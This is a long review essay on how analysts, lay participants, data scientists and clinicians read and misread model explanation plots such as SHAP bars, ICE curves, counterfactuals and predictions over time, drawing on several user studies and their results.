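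Accuracy fell because short cases drop out of the calculation once they finish. These cases are easier to predict because they are closer to their end. When Teinemaa and colleagues counted only the cases that reached the maximum length, accuracy rose or stayed level as the prefix grew longer. So for someone following a single case, a later prediction is usually at least as accurate as an earlier one.

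Their experiments with smoothing point the same way. Exponential smoothing replaces each new score with a weighted average of that score and the previous smoothed one:

$$s_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}_t + \alpha\, s_{t-1}$$

Here ŷ is the classifier's score after event *t*, and α is the weight on earlier scores. With α at 0.8, the bank request's scores of 40, 55, 85 and 90 become 40, 43, 51 and 59. The final warning is much weaker, and the score crosses the threshold of 50 one event later. Teinemaa and colleagues found that smoothing made predictions steadier but slightly less accurate.

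The principle is least safe when developers train a separate classifier for each prefix length, which is one way to handle features defined by their position in the case, like those in the warm-up plots. Teinemaa and colleagues saw the accuracy of such classifiers drop suddenly at particular lengths, such as 24 events in one of the sepsis tasks. If an analyst's latest prefix has one of those lengths, the newest prediction may be worse than the one before it.

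Decision-makers who see only the last prefix also can't tell whether its explanation is likely to stay the same after the next event. Teinemaa and colleagues imagine a hospital where the classifier first predicts that a patient will need intensive care, then standard care after one procedure, then intensive care again after another. Staff who follow the latest prediction move her each time. They would have done better to ignore the second prediction, and a record of earlier predictions would at least show them that the classifier keeps changing its output.

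To measure this, they start with the average change in a case's score from one event to the next, whether up or down. For a case with *T* events and scores *y*₁ to *y*_T, this is

$$d = \frac{|y_2-y_1| + |y_3-y_2| + \dots + |y_T-y_{T-1}|}{T-1}$$

A classifier's temporal stability is one minus the average of *d* over all cases. The bank request's score changes by 15, 30 and 5 points, an average of 16.7. On a scale from 0 to 1 that average is 0.167, so the request's stability is 0.83.

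Rizzi and colleagues applied the idea of plotting successive predictions to attributions, which can behave differently. A score can stay at 90 while the ranking of the reasons for it changes. A change in ranking can also mislead, because the expected reading of the medical plot records only which feature came first at each length. Suppose that, after one more event, the attribution for age fell from 0.30 to 0.29 and the attribution for the prescription rose from 0.28 to 0.31. The main reason would have changed, but neither attribution would have moved by more than 0.03. An analyst should look at the size of the changes as well as the order before calling the explanation unstable.

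Some of the movement in a line may come from the attribution method rather than from the case. If the attributions are poor, an analyst can read every point on the line correctly and still be wrong about the model. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six attribution methods on three hospital prediction tasks, with three models for each task. The tests removed the features that a method marked as important, or as unimportant, and measured how far the prediction dropped. LIME and DeepLIFT, two well-known alternatives to SHAP, each did worse than highlighting features at random in three of the nine combinations of model and task. SHAP did better than random in all nine, though it was less faithful to the models than the best methods.

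How much the history should count depends on the decision. The bank in the scenario can run its risk assessment later in the process, so it could wait for one more event to see whether the explanation holds. A doctor about to operate, or a bank about to hand a debt to collectors, can't easily undo the decision if the explanation behind it changes the next day.

Even then, instability is a reason not to rely on the explanation, but it doesn't justify the "no" that Rizzi and colleagues expected. It isn't evidence that rehabilitation would fail to help this patient, and withholding treatment has consequences too.

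### Confirming one plot with another

Seven of the eight analysts, all except PF2, used more than one plot to make their decisions. Many used the dataset plot to confirm what they had seen in the single-prediction or over-time plot. BF1 would have said no based on the current plot alone, but took the earlier plot into account and said, "If I consider a combination between the two, yes".

Rizzi and colleagues see this as a strength and infer that showing all the plots at once would have helped. They don't say which task BF1 was doing, so it is hard to say whether combining the plots helped. If it was the medical task with the over-time plot, the expected answer was no, and combining the plots led BF1 away from it. In any of the other over-time and dataset tasks, the expected answer was yes, so combining the plots would have corrected a mistake.

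Two plots can support each other only if they explain the same case. In the warm-up, the single-prediction plot and the over-time plot both explained insurance claim 4633. In the financial scenario, the single-prediction plot explained request 2 and the over-time plot explained request 3. An analyst who used the first to confirm the second would have been using one customer's attributions to explain another customer's score. Rizzi and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch, which is easy to miss when the plots have the same features and layout.

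The dataset plot covers all past cases, so an analyst can reasonably compare it with either of the others. But it isn't independent evidence, because it summarises the records the classifier learned from. If patients with rehabilitation recovered faster in those records, the dataset plot will show it. The classifier will probably have learned the same pattern, and its attributions will then agree with the plot. That agreement is a fair sign that the classifier has picked up something in the data, but it adds hardly any reason to think that rehabilitation speeds recovery.

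In the medical scenario, rehabilitation must follow surgery, so all the surgical patients should be in the group with rehabilitation. Any difference in recovery between patients with and without rehabilitation is therefore partly a difference between surgery and other treatments. The dataset plot doesn't separate the effect of rehabilitation from that of surgery, and a classifier trained on the same records may not separate them cleanly either.

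A disagreement between plots can be more useful. Suppose one plot shows that requests with a risk assessment usually avoid collection, but in another plot, for a single request, the bar for the missing assessment *lowers* the score. Both plots may be correct, and the difference would suggest that something else about this request changes how a missing assessment affects the classifier's score. An analyst who looked at only one plot would have no reason to investigate.

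### Better readers who recommend less

Rizzi and colleagues conclude that the analysts with expertise in prediction found the plots easier to understand but harder to use for decisions. Their examples only partly support the claim that these analysts found the plots easier to understand. The table lists each analyst's years of general experience and the misreadings for which Rizzi and colleagues name that analyst.

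| Analyst | Years in process management | Years in predictive monitoring | Reported misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM1 | 12 | 2 | Took the highest final value as "stable"; used only the last prefix |
| BM2 | 4 | 0 | Took row order as importance; used only the last prefix |
| BF1 | 15 | 2 | Took class imbalance as a sign of an unreliable model |
| BF2 | 13 | 3 | Took row order as importance |
| PM1 | 14 | 7 | None |
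| PM2 | 10 | 2 | Took row order as time; struggled to see the over-time plot as a series; used only the last prefix |
| PF1 | 12 | 8 | Struggled to see the over-time plot as a series; used only the last prefix; took class imbalance as a sign of an unreliable model |
| PF2 | 7 | 7 | None |

PM1 and PF2 did well, but PM2 and PF1 have the longest entries, and PF1 had the most experience of predictive monitoring. The groups also overlap in experience. PM2 counts as an expert with two years, the same as BM1 and BF1 and one year less than BF2. An entry of "none" doesn't prove that an analyst read everything correctly, since Rizzi and colleagues gave examples rather than a full count. In the questionnaire, the experts rated the plots as easier to use, but the difference was minimal for the single-prediction and over-time plots.

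The reluctance to recommend anything is clearer. PM1 wanted to pass any suggestion on to a specialist, and PM2 stressed that a good outcome was not guaranteed. The other group was more willing to commit, often based on what they already believed. BM2 was ready to make rehabilitation general practice because of "a feeling that those cases are very rare".

PF2 went furthest. Looking at the young patient with the good prediction, PF2 agreed that her age had contributed to it, and thought from general knowledge that youth probably does cause faster recovery. But when it came to treatment, PF2 said, "we don't have anything to make recommendations here". According to the preprint, PF2 refused to carry out part of the tasks. In the journal version, PF2 "could not make a decision". (Neither fits perfectly with another passage, which lists PF2 among six analysts who would make the risk assessment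 compulsory once they had considered its cost.)

PF2's answer may have been the best that anyone gave. The expected answers wrongly take an attribution as a reason for or against treatment. One expected answer is that a patient should have rehabilitation because her slow recovery "is due to" not having it, but her bar doesn't show what the score would be with rehabilitation, let alone what would happen to her leg. Another is that a patient doesn't need rehabilitation because her quick recovery is due to her age, but she might recover faster still with it, and if she has had surgery, the rules of the scenario require it anyway.

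BM1 had the same problem. The bar for having no rehabilitation was −0.15, and BM1 asked whether it would become +0.85 if the patient did have it. The plot doesn't show whether it would. PF2 wanted randomised trials or "bandit tests", which try different actions on new cases and gradually favour the one that works best. Either method could show whether rehabilitation helps. PF2 would get full marks under an answer key that accepts "cannot tell from this", but several of the analysts who made the expected decisions would not.

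### Other studies of explanations over time

Before this study, there was less evidence on how analysts read such plots. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* reports an evaluation with real and potential process analysts, but Rizzi and colleagues point out that it relied on a questionnaire and did not observe people using the plots. Two other studies tested how well people read explanations of time series, but neither asked them to choose between the last point and the whole line.

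*CGS-Mask* (2023) reports a small test in which participants saw charts of the importance of four features over ten time steps and had to work out which features mattered. With charts that gave the importance as numbers, they were right 40.6 per cent of the time and took about 19 seconds. With the simplified charts that the paper proposes, they were right 85.4 per cent of the time and took about 6 seconds. The comparison comes from the developers of the simplified charts, but the low figure for the numerical ones suggests that many people struggle to follow several attributions over time, even when they have no decision to make.

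A larger experiment shows how people can go wrong even when an explanation points to the right moment. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 online participants curves with a heatmap over the part that had supposedly determined an AI's classification. A peak in that part meant class A and a valley meant class B. There was no real AI, and the curves had so many other peaks and valleys that participants needed the heatmap to find the right one. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

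When the heatmap covered exactly the right part, participants averaged 69 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some did very well, while others stayed close to chance. Baer and colleagues then asked them what pattern the AI used. Of the 51 people who had seen the accurate heatmaps, 14 named the peaks or valleys, 31 named something else, and 6 named no pattern in the curve. Some participants predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong pattern.

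Baer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the participant named, for example, the general trend of the curve or the position of the highlighted part. The position was random and unrelated to the class, so a participant who relied on it was treating the timing as meaningful in itself. The four process analysts who trusted the last prefix did have a reason to care about time, since later predictions tend to be more accurate.

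Participants also mostly failed to compensate for a slightly misplaced heatmap. When Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap so that only 70 per cent of it covered the correct part, average accuracy fell to 54 per cent, and no participant got more than 15 of the 20 curves right.

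## Drawing conclusions that the plot does not contain

The four analysts who used only the last prefix ignored part of the over-time plot. A reader can also read a whole plot correctly and then mistakenly infer an answer that the plot does not contain. BM1 came close to this mistake when wondering how the bar for rehabilitation would change if the patient had rehabilitation.

In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues wanted to find out whether people notice that a plot does not contain the answer or supply one themselves.

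### Nine people and one credit application

The nine participants, P1 to P9, had all applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. They looked at the case of Alex, whose application for a higher credit limit had scored 31 when he needed 50. The score came from a small neural network that used six features, including his number of loans and the percentage of repayments he made on time.

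Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: a single-prediction plot of SHAP values, a set of ICE curves, and a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest changes to a case's features that would lead to a different outcome. After two minutes with each, participants answered the four questions from the study's answer key. They had to use only that explanation and say how they reached each answer.

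Participants generally found the answer when the explanation contained it, but they rarely pointed out that it was missing. The table shows the assumptions they used instead.

| Explanation | Question it can't answer | What participants assumed | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prediction plot | What if the feature increased? | The sign and length of the bar show the effect of changing the feature | 4 |
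| Single-prediction plot | What should Alex change? | The direction of the bar shows which way to move the feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most? | The ones in the smallest set of changes | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Did the feature raise or lower the score? | The direction of the suggested change shows it | 4 |
| Counterfactual | What if the feature increased? | The effect continues in the same direction | 1 |
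| ICE curves | Which features mattered most? | The size or shape of the curve shows it | 9 |
| ICE curves | Did the feature raise or lower the score? | The position of the curve at the present value shows it | 6 |
| ICE curves | Does this hold for other applicants? | The same trends and slopes apply to everyone | 9 |

Everyone made at least three of these eight mistakes. P3 made the fewest, and P4 and P6 made the most, with six each. The low counts in some rows don't prove that the other participants recognised the limit, because Xuan and colleagues list who used each assumption but not what the others said.

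Participants gave reasons that were sensible enough to be persuasive. P1 looked at three negative bars and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But one of the six features was the percentage of available credit the applicant had already used. A negative bar for that feature would more likely come from a high value, in which case P1's advice would make things worse. P2 thought Alex's record of paying on time mattered most because its curve was the steepest, but most of an ICE curve covers values that Alex doesn't have.

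A single counterfactual can mislead in several ways. The bank's model adds 10 points for one open account, 20 for two and −5 for three. An applicant with one account is 10 points short of a loan, so the counterfactual is to open one more. A low income may have lowered this applicant's score by 30 points, but it could still be missing from the counterfactual if it would have to rise a long way to raise the score by 10. Seven of the nine participants would presumably conclude that the number of accounts had mattered most. P6 thought that a feature that had to increase "must have contributed negatively", but this applicant's one account added 10 points. P6 also expected the effect to continue in the same direction, but a third account would lower the score by 25 points.

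### A dashboard and a chatbot

Rizzi and colleagues suggested that their analysts would have done better if they had seen all the plots at once. The second stage of the interviews gives some reason to doubt this. Xuan and colleagues put Alex's three explanations on one dashboard, which then contained the answers to all four questions. Participants went through the questions again and said which explanation they were using for each.

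Participants often settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for several questions. They then ignored the other explanations or used them to confirm what they already thought. P1 ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP bars seemed to agree, and took this as evidence that the curves were a valid way to rank features.

A check like P1's will often give the right answer because, in a linear model, a feature with a steep curve tends to have a long bar unless its value is close to average. P1 could use the wrong method on several applicants in a row and get the right ranking each time.

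P6 decided that the number of loans had raised Alex's score because Alex's value was at the peak of the ICE curve. P6 took it as further support that the counterfactual did not include an increase in the number of loans. Six participants had made this mistake with the ICE curves in the first stage, but P6 was not one of them, so the dashboard may have encouraged a new error. P7 gave up on the SHAP bars, saying "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for", and relied on the ICE curves for questions that required the bars.

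By this stage, participants had answered every question three times and had opinions to defend. People who started with the dashboard might have used it more flexibly.

In the third stage, participants chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about it. A language model interpreted each question and selected a suitable method from a fixed list. Separate software then ran that method on the credit model, so the language model didn't generate the numbers. If someone looking at an ICE curve asked which feature mattered most, the chatbot would show them a chart of SHAP values but wouldn't tell them that they couldn't have found the answer in the curve.

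This made the right information easier to find, but the errors often remained. P8 read about the SHAP values and still regarded the features in the counterfactual as the important ones. P7 asked why ICE curves couldn't rank features and preferred to keep using them, because they showed "where I am now but also [about] the changes". P7 was right that this is useful to an applicant, since an ICE curve shows more than a bar does about the effect of a change, but it doesn't show how much a feature contributed to the present score.

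P1 asked which features mattered most across all applicants and couldn't understand why the ranking differed from Alex's, a good question that the chatbot couldn't answer.

There is less evidence from these two stages than from the first. Xuan and colleagues give no counts for them, and their examples come from only four of the nine participants. They also say that P8 "continued" to treat the features in the counterfactual as important, but P8 isn't one of the seven people listed as doing so in the first stage, so the counts are best treated as approximate. Still, the failures convinced Xuan and colleagues that a chatbot should first say why an explanation can't answer a question, and they later tested such a chatbot with 316 people.

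### Why the explanations leak

Xuan and colleagues call an explanation *leaky* if people have to know something it hides to interpret it correctly. They borrowed the word from software engineering. Programmers can save a file without knowing how a disk works, because the operating system handles the details. This abstraction leaks when the disk fails in a way that programmers can't understand without knowing those details.

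Similarly, a SHAP plot doesn't show that each bar compares the present value with an average. Readers can find the longest bar without knowing this, but they need to know it to work out what would happen if the feature increased. Otherwise they have to guess what the bar measures. If they guess that it measures whether the applicant has enough of something, they get a clear answer, and nothing on the plot shows that it is unfounded.

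Many researchers attribute such errors to the reader, especially to cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies in how people judge evidence. Xuan and colleagues accept that biases influence which assumption a person makes, but argue that the person needs an assumption only because the explanation hides something relevant. They also distinguish leakiness from limited scope. Every explanation has a limited scope, which does no harm until someone asks for more than the explanation contains.

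The remedy depends on why people draw these conclusions. If the only problem were missing information, adding more plots should solve it, but the dashboard suggests that it doesn't. If the only problem were bias, the main remedy would be to change how people reason. If the problem is that explanations hide details people sometimes need, designers should reveal those details when someone asks a question that depends on them.

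This account fits the first stage of the interviews better than the second. P1 could see the SHAP bars but used them only to support a ranking taken from the ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues describe this as consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already believes. The interviews also can't show how much of the error comes from the hidden details and how much from the reader, because all nine participants lacked the same details. Separating the two would require a comparison with people who know how the explanations work.

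### Two hundred people who could answer "cannot infer"

The interview questions may have caused some of the errors. "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that there is an answer, and a polite participant may feel obliged to give one. The wording can't explain all the errors, because similar ones were common in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, where Xuan and colleagues offered "cannot infer from the explanation" as an answer to every question.

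The 200 participants were crowd workers in the United Kingdom, and 79 per cent of them said they had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four explanations of a model that predicted disease risk:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a counterfactual
- the complete model, either as a decision tree or as an equation with its coefficients
- a *decision surface*, which works like an ICE curve for two features at once and shows how one person's prediction changes as both vary

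With two statements for each explanation, "cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight. Participants chose it 1.9 times on average.

For statements that the explanation could settle, 85 per cent of answers were correct with the decision surface, 68 per cent with the bar chart, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the complete model. For statements that it couldn't settle, the best result was 39 per cent, with the counterfactual. Random guessing among the three possible answers would get 33 per cent.

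Both the counterfactual and the decision surface came with the statement that body mass index and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in the person's result, which neither explanation could show. To agree with it, participants had to make the same unsupported inference as the interviewees who took the features in Alex's counterfactual, or those with the steepest ICE curves, to be the most important.

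Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to over-interpret the explanations they understand best, though their results only partly support this. Participants found the counterfactual fairly hard and over-interpreted it the least, which fits the conclusion. But they found the complete model at least as hard, and in the main statistical analysis they were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the bar chart or the decision surface. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been trickier.

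Participants who did well on what the explanations showed were not significantly better or worse than others at recognising what was missing. A person can therefore pass a test on what a plot shows and still draw conclusions that go beyond it.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve this. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation showed whether a statement was true or false, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When it didn't, those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". This reversal was statistically significant for the bar chart and the complete model, but not for the other two explanations.

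### Overrating one's own understanding

Explanations of single cases may also lead people to believe that they understand the whole model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people still believe this after their understanding is examined. They suspected an *illusion of explanatory depth*, a term coined by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. People tend to think they understand how a bicycle or a rainbow works, but they rate their understanding lower once they have to explain it.

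Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. A cell was red if the feature's SHAP value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger values. Participants could load another 16 requests, or make up their own and see what the model predicted.

Forty people from a university mailing list took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers with university degrees took part alone. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant that they could name the features the model used, 4 that they understood the relative importance of the features, and 7 that they understood the effects of individual values and how features interact. The average ratings were:

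| Task just completed | With a moderator (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions about what it would predict | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the crowd workers 2.66. Guessing would give 1.86. 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the crowd workers lowered their ratings between exploring the SHAP values and seeing the correct answers.

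Having to write an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings, as in the original psychology experiments, but did not significantly change the crowd workers' ratings. The crowd workers also spent less time on it, 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself exposes gaps in understanding only if one makes the effort.

The evidence that SHAP values cause the illusion is weaker. The crowd workers already rated themselves at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and the explanations added only 0.42. Their final rating was lower than their first, so they must have been overconfident from the start. Most people would also lower their rating after learning they had got most of a test wrong.

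Chromik and colleagues also didn't give the prediction test to anyone who hadn't seen the SHAP values, so the scores don't show whether the explanations helped. In the wider research, according to Baer and colleagues, some kinds of explanation have made people better at predicting what a model will do, while others have made no difference or been associated with worse results.

### From single cases to general rules

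Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of how they formed their beliefs about the model. Looking for patterns was reasonable, since they had SHAP values for many loan requests, but they found it difficult to decide how widely a pattern would hold. One participant sorted the table, loaded several new sets of requests and concluded that "credit history correlates with the prediction without dependencies". Some sets later, a request broke the rule.

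All six realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Some remembered a striking case as a rule, such as "Self-employed in rural areas are high risk", which left out another feature that had affected the prediction. Some also assumed that increasing a feature, such as the number of dependents, would always push the risk in the same direction. When they found cases where it didn't, they called the AI illogical.

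P1's misreading of the bars in the interviews would lead to bad advice for Alex. A lender who thinks the model is illogical may instead reject a sound prediction because it conflicts with a rule that the model never used.

The interviewees had seen ICE curves for only one applicant, but all nine expected the same trends to apply to others. That would be true of an additive model, but in a neural network, the same change in a feature can affect the score differently depending on the applicant's other features.

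### Lay readers and professionals

None of these participants was making a decision at work. The scenarios in both studies by Xuan and colleagues involved explaining results to the people affected, such as credit card customers. The lenders in the crowd-lending study had no money at stake. Chromik and colleagues warn that physicians and risk managers may reason very differently from the educated lay participants in their study.

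Professional knowledge could help or hurt. A credit officer knows that using most of one's available credit looks bad, so is unlikely to assume, as P1 did, that a negative bar means a low value. But the officer may also know so much about borrowers that every question seems answerable, and may not notice when an answer comes from that knowledge rather than from the plot.

The 200-person study gives only a hint of whether technical training helps. Participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics got an average of 2.74 of the four statements about visible content right, compared with 2.46 for the rest. They were not significantly better at recognising what an explanation left out. Only seven of the 200 claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning, so these results provide very little evidence about experts.

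Some experts make the same mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to the methods behind these plots, lists unsupported claims from published applied papers. One is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Four of the nine interviewees made a looser version of this assumption about Alex's bars.

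## Whether expertise prevents misreading

The researchers whose applied papers contain that mistake were presumably experts in their own fields, and they knew enough about machine learning to train a model, but they still misread an attribution. At least three kinds of expertise matter for reading an explanation plot, and a person can have one without the others. The table lists what each should do in the bank example.

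| Expertise | What this person knows | Errors it should prevent | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | How estates, heirs and debts work | Acting on advice that makes no practical sense | Misreading the axis; answering from memory instead of from the plot |
| Machine learning | How the classifier learned from past requests | Taking a fault in the records for a fact about customers | Misreading the axis |
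| The explanation method | That a bar of 30 measures a difference from a baseline | Taking the bar for a probability or for the effect of a change | Missing a fault in the records; recommending something that won't work |

People can use an explanation method regularly without understanding how it works. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 worked with methods such as SHAP and LIME, and 16 had done so for more than a year. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but nobody claimed to understand the inner workings of any other method. Even so, 21 of the 26 looked at the signs of attributions, and 19 compared features by sign, rank and size. These are self-reports, so they don't show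 how many people misread the signs.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Data scientists should have the second kind of expertise and some of the third. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data, which came from the 1994 US census. For 10 per cent of the high earners, they replaced age with the average, 38, a common way to fill in missing values, so the model's predictions jumped at exactly 38.

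Six participants used an additive model with its own plots, and five used SHAP plots of a model built from decision trees. All 11 had a printed tutorial. Only four questioned the pattern at 38, although Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. They did better on a question that didn't depend on the plots. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

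One participant, P9, said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." P9 read the plot correctly, since an age of 38 did raise that model's predictions the most, but was wrong to accept the pattern as sensible. P8 was more careful and ran a statistical test on the data, which agreed with the plot, and concluded "All's good!" But the data contained the false ages, so the test reproduced the error.

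These sessions mainly show over-trust, though they are often cited as evidence that experts misread plots. Knowledge of machine learning should have protected the participants from over-trust, but it didn't for seven of the 11.

The survey that followed comes closer to testing readings. The 197 participants had all rated their experience of machine learning at 3 or more out of 7. After answering questions about three types of plot, they had to describe what the axes represented. One axis always showed a score, such as the SHAP value. Kaur and colleagues sorted the descriptions of that axis as follows:

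| Description of the score axis | Plot of one case | Plot of one feature | Plot of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

People in the last row often thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual outcome. In the bank example, they might read the bar of 30 as a 30 per cent chance of collection.

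The figures may somewhat understate how much people understood. Participants typed free-text answers near the end of a survey that took about 44 minutes, and someone who wrote only "SHAP value" may have known more than that. Fatigue or brevity is less likely to explain the answers of the roughly half who showed no understanding at all.

Participants also answered four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature was the third most important. Those who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, got more of these right. This experience and other facts about their background together accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in scores. Self-rated familiarity with the explanation tools made no significant difference once the analysis included general experience. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and it can't show that experience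 causes better reading, since people who are good with charts may be more likely to stay in the field.

More experienced participants were also less willing to deploy the model, just as the process analysts with expertise in prediction were slower to recommend anything. There were exceptions in both directions. The spike in the late thirties worried a participant with two months' experience, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags as confirmed by the explanations".

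That second participant saw a deliberately wrong explanation. For about half of the survey's participants, Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about it or its data. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

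### Quick answers from ready-made plots

Kaur's next study, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), offers an explanation for this. It starts from *bounded rationality*, the idea that people reason within limits of time, attention and information. They often *satisfice*, meaning they stop at the first option that seems good enough instead of comparing them all. A clear chart might encourage this by making an answer look obvious.

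The experiment had 119 machine learning practitioners, with an average of more than three years' experience. They worked with the same census data, again with faults in it, and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Kaur and colleagues assigned each person to one of five set-ups:

| Set-up | People | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 | 59% |
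| Static plots of an additive model | 24 | 3.9 | 44% |
| Static SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 42% |
| Interactive dashboard for the additive model | 22 | 3.3 | 41% |
| Interactive tool with SHAP values | 23 | 4.6 | 42% |

The results for the four groups with tools are even worse than they look. Two of the five possible answers to each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40 per cent.

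Some wrong answers, however, were more tempting than others. In one question, participants saw the attributions for one person and had to work out what the model had predicted. The model had predicted a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong answer was based on a large negative bar for the model's starting value, and another on the common belief that people who have never married earn less. When participants chose a plausible but wrong answer, they mostly chose the one that the chart made look obvious, which suggests that they were glancing quickly at the chart more than guessing blindly.

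The first group could still produce plots by writing code, and for the question just described, they could open a hint that contained the chart. The experiment therefore compares explanations that people had to work for with explanations they were given. The extra effort may have helped the first group more than the absence of tools did.

None of the measures of experience predicted whether people would satisfice. People who had spent more hours with explanation tools chose fewer of the visually obvious wrong answers, but experience explained only about 9 per cent of the variation. Although this analysis was also exploratory, it is the best evidence here that practice with the method reduces a specific error.

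Experience can also give people a reason not to look at the plot. P108 said that "even without looking at feature importance, I could make guesses of the prediction". Someone who thinks this way may never find out that they can't read the plot.

Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy either. People who were more confident that they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately in the 2020 survey (a correlation of 0.49) but to get fewer answers right in the 2024 experiment (−0.25). One possible reason is that people could read the answers to the earlier questions straight off the chart, while the later questions required some reasoning. But the 2024 group without ready-made explanations was also less confident and more accurate than the others, which alone could produce a negative correlation.

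### Experts who skim and novices who study

If experience makes people skim, novices might sometimes read plots better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which Kaur also worked on, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Each thought aloud while exploring SHAP plots of a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, then answered ten multiple-choice questions.

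Novices got 80.9 per cent of their answers right and experts 74.2 per cent. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two groups worked. Experts formed a hypothesis about the data, looked closely at one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest. Novices spent more time on the tutorial, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the plots before answering.

The scores do little to support this account, though it is a reasonable description of what the researchers saw. The gap is two-thirds of one question, and scores within each group varied by far more than that. Naqvi and colleagues report no significance test, but from the averages and spreads they give, the standard error of the gap is about 7 percentage points, slightly more than the gap itself. Participants could also answer with methods other than SHAP, so a correct answer doesn't prove they read a plot correctly.

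The two groups were not far apart in expertise either. The planned rule was that people who scored at least 67 per cent on a test of AI knowledge would count as experts, with rare exceptions where an interview suggested otherwise. In the published list of participants, seven of the 11 novices scored above 67 per cent, one of them with 93.55 per cent, and one expert scored 45.16 per cent. The experts had been in their jobs for less than two years on average, and nobody in the study was older than 30, so the study is better described as comparing people at two early stages of their careers.

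We learn more from the recordings about the kinds of mistakes people made. P6, a novice, remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and used this to confirm the prediction for one passenger. P16, another novice, read the plots as showing that women were more likely to survive, as they were on the real ship. P6 had apparently reversed the direction and then found support for the mistake.

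Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished these from faults in SHAP itself. P19, an expert, was "not sure" whether a value of −0.86 was "actually a slope". It isn't, for the same reason that a bar of −10 for open accounts doesn't tell an applicant what effect another account would have. P19 knew enough about machine learning to ask the right question, but answering it required knowledge of SHAP. Experts with such doubts usually ignored SHAP and wrote their own code, which avoids a misreading but doesn't correct it.

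### Cardiologists and a plot that matched

Doctors usually have domain expertise without the other two kinds. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The participants saw a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. For one patient, they saw SHAP bars, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule based on two of the values. Before seeing each one, they heard a brief explanation of how to read it.

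Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP bars first, and 14 said the bars helped them understand the prediction. Ten said the bars agreed with their own clinical view. The longest bar was for NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, and one cardiologist said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

Haas and colleagues recorded seven participants as unclear about what the SHAP values meant. Several found the axis labels and units confusing at first, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The researchers say that a brief explanation resolved the confusion, but they were studying opinions and did not check the participants' readings against correct answers. When shown the counterfactuals, six participants mistook three alternative scenarios for successive measurements of the same patient. That is a sensible way to read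 a table of blood values in a hospital, so professional habit may have encouraged the error.

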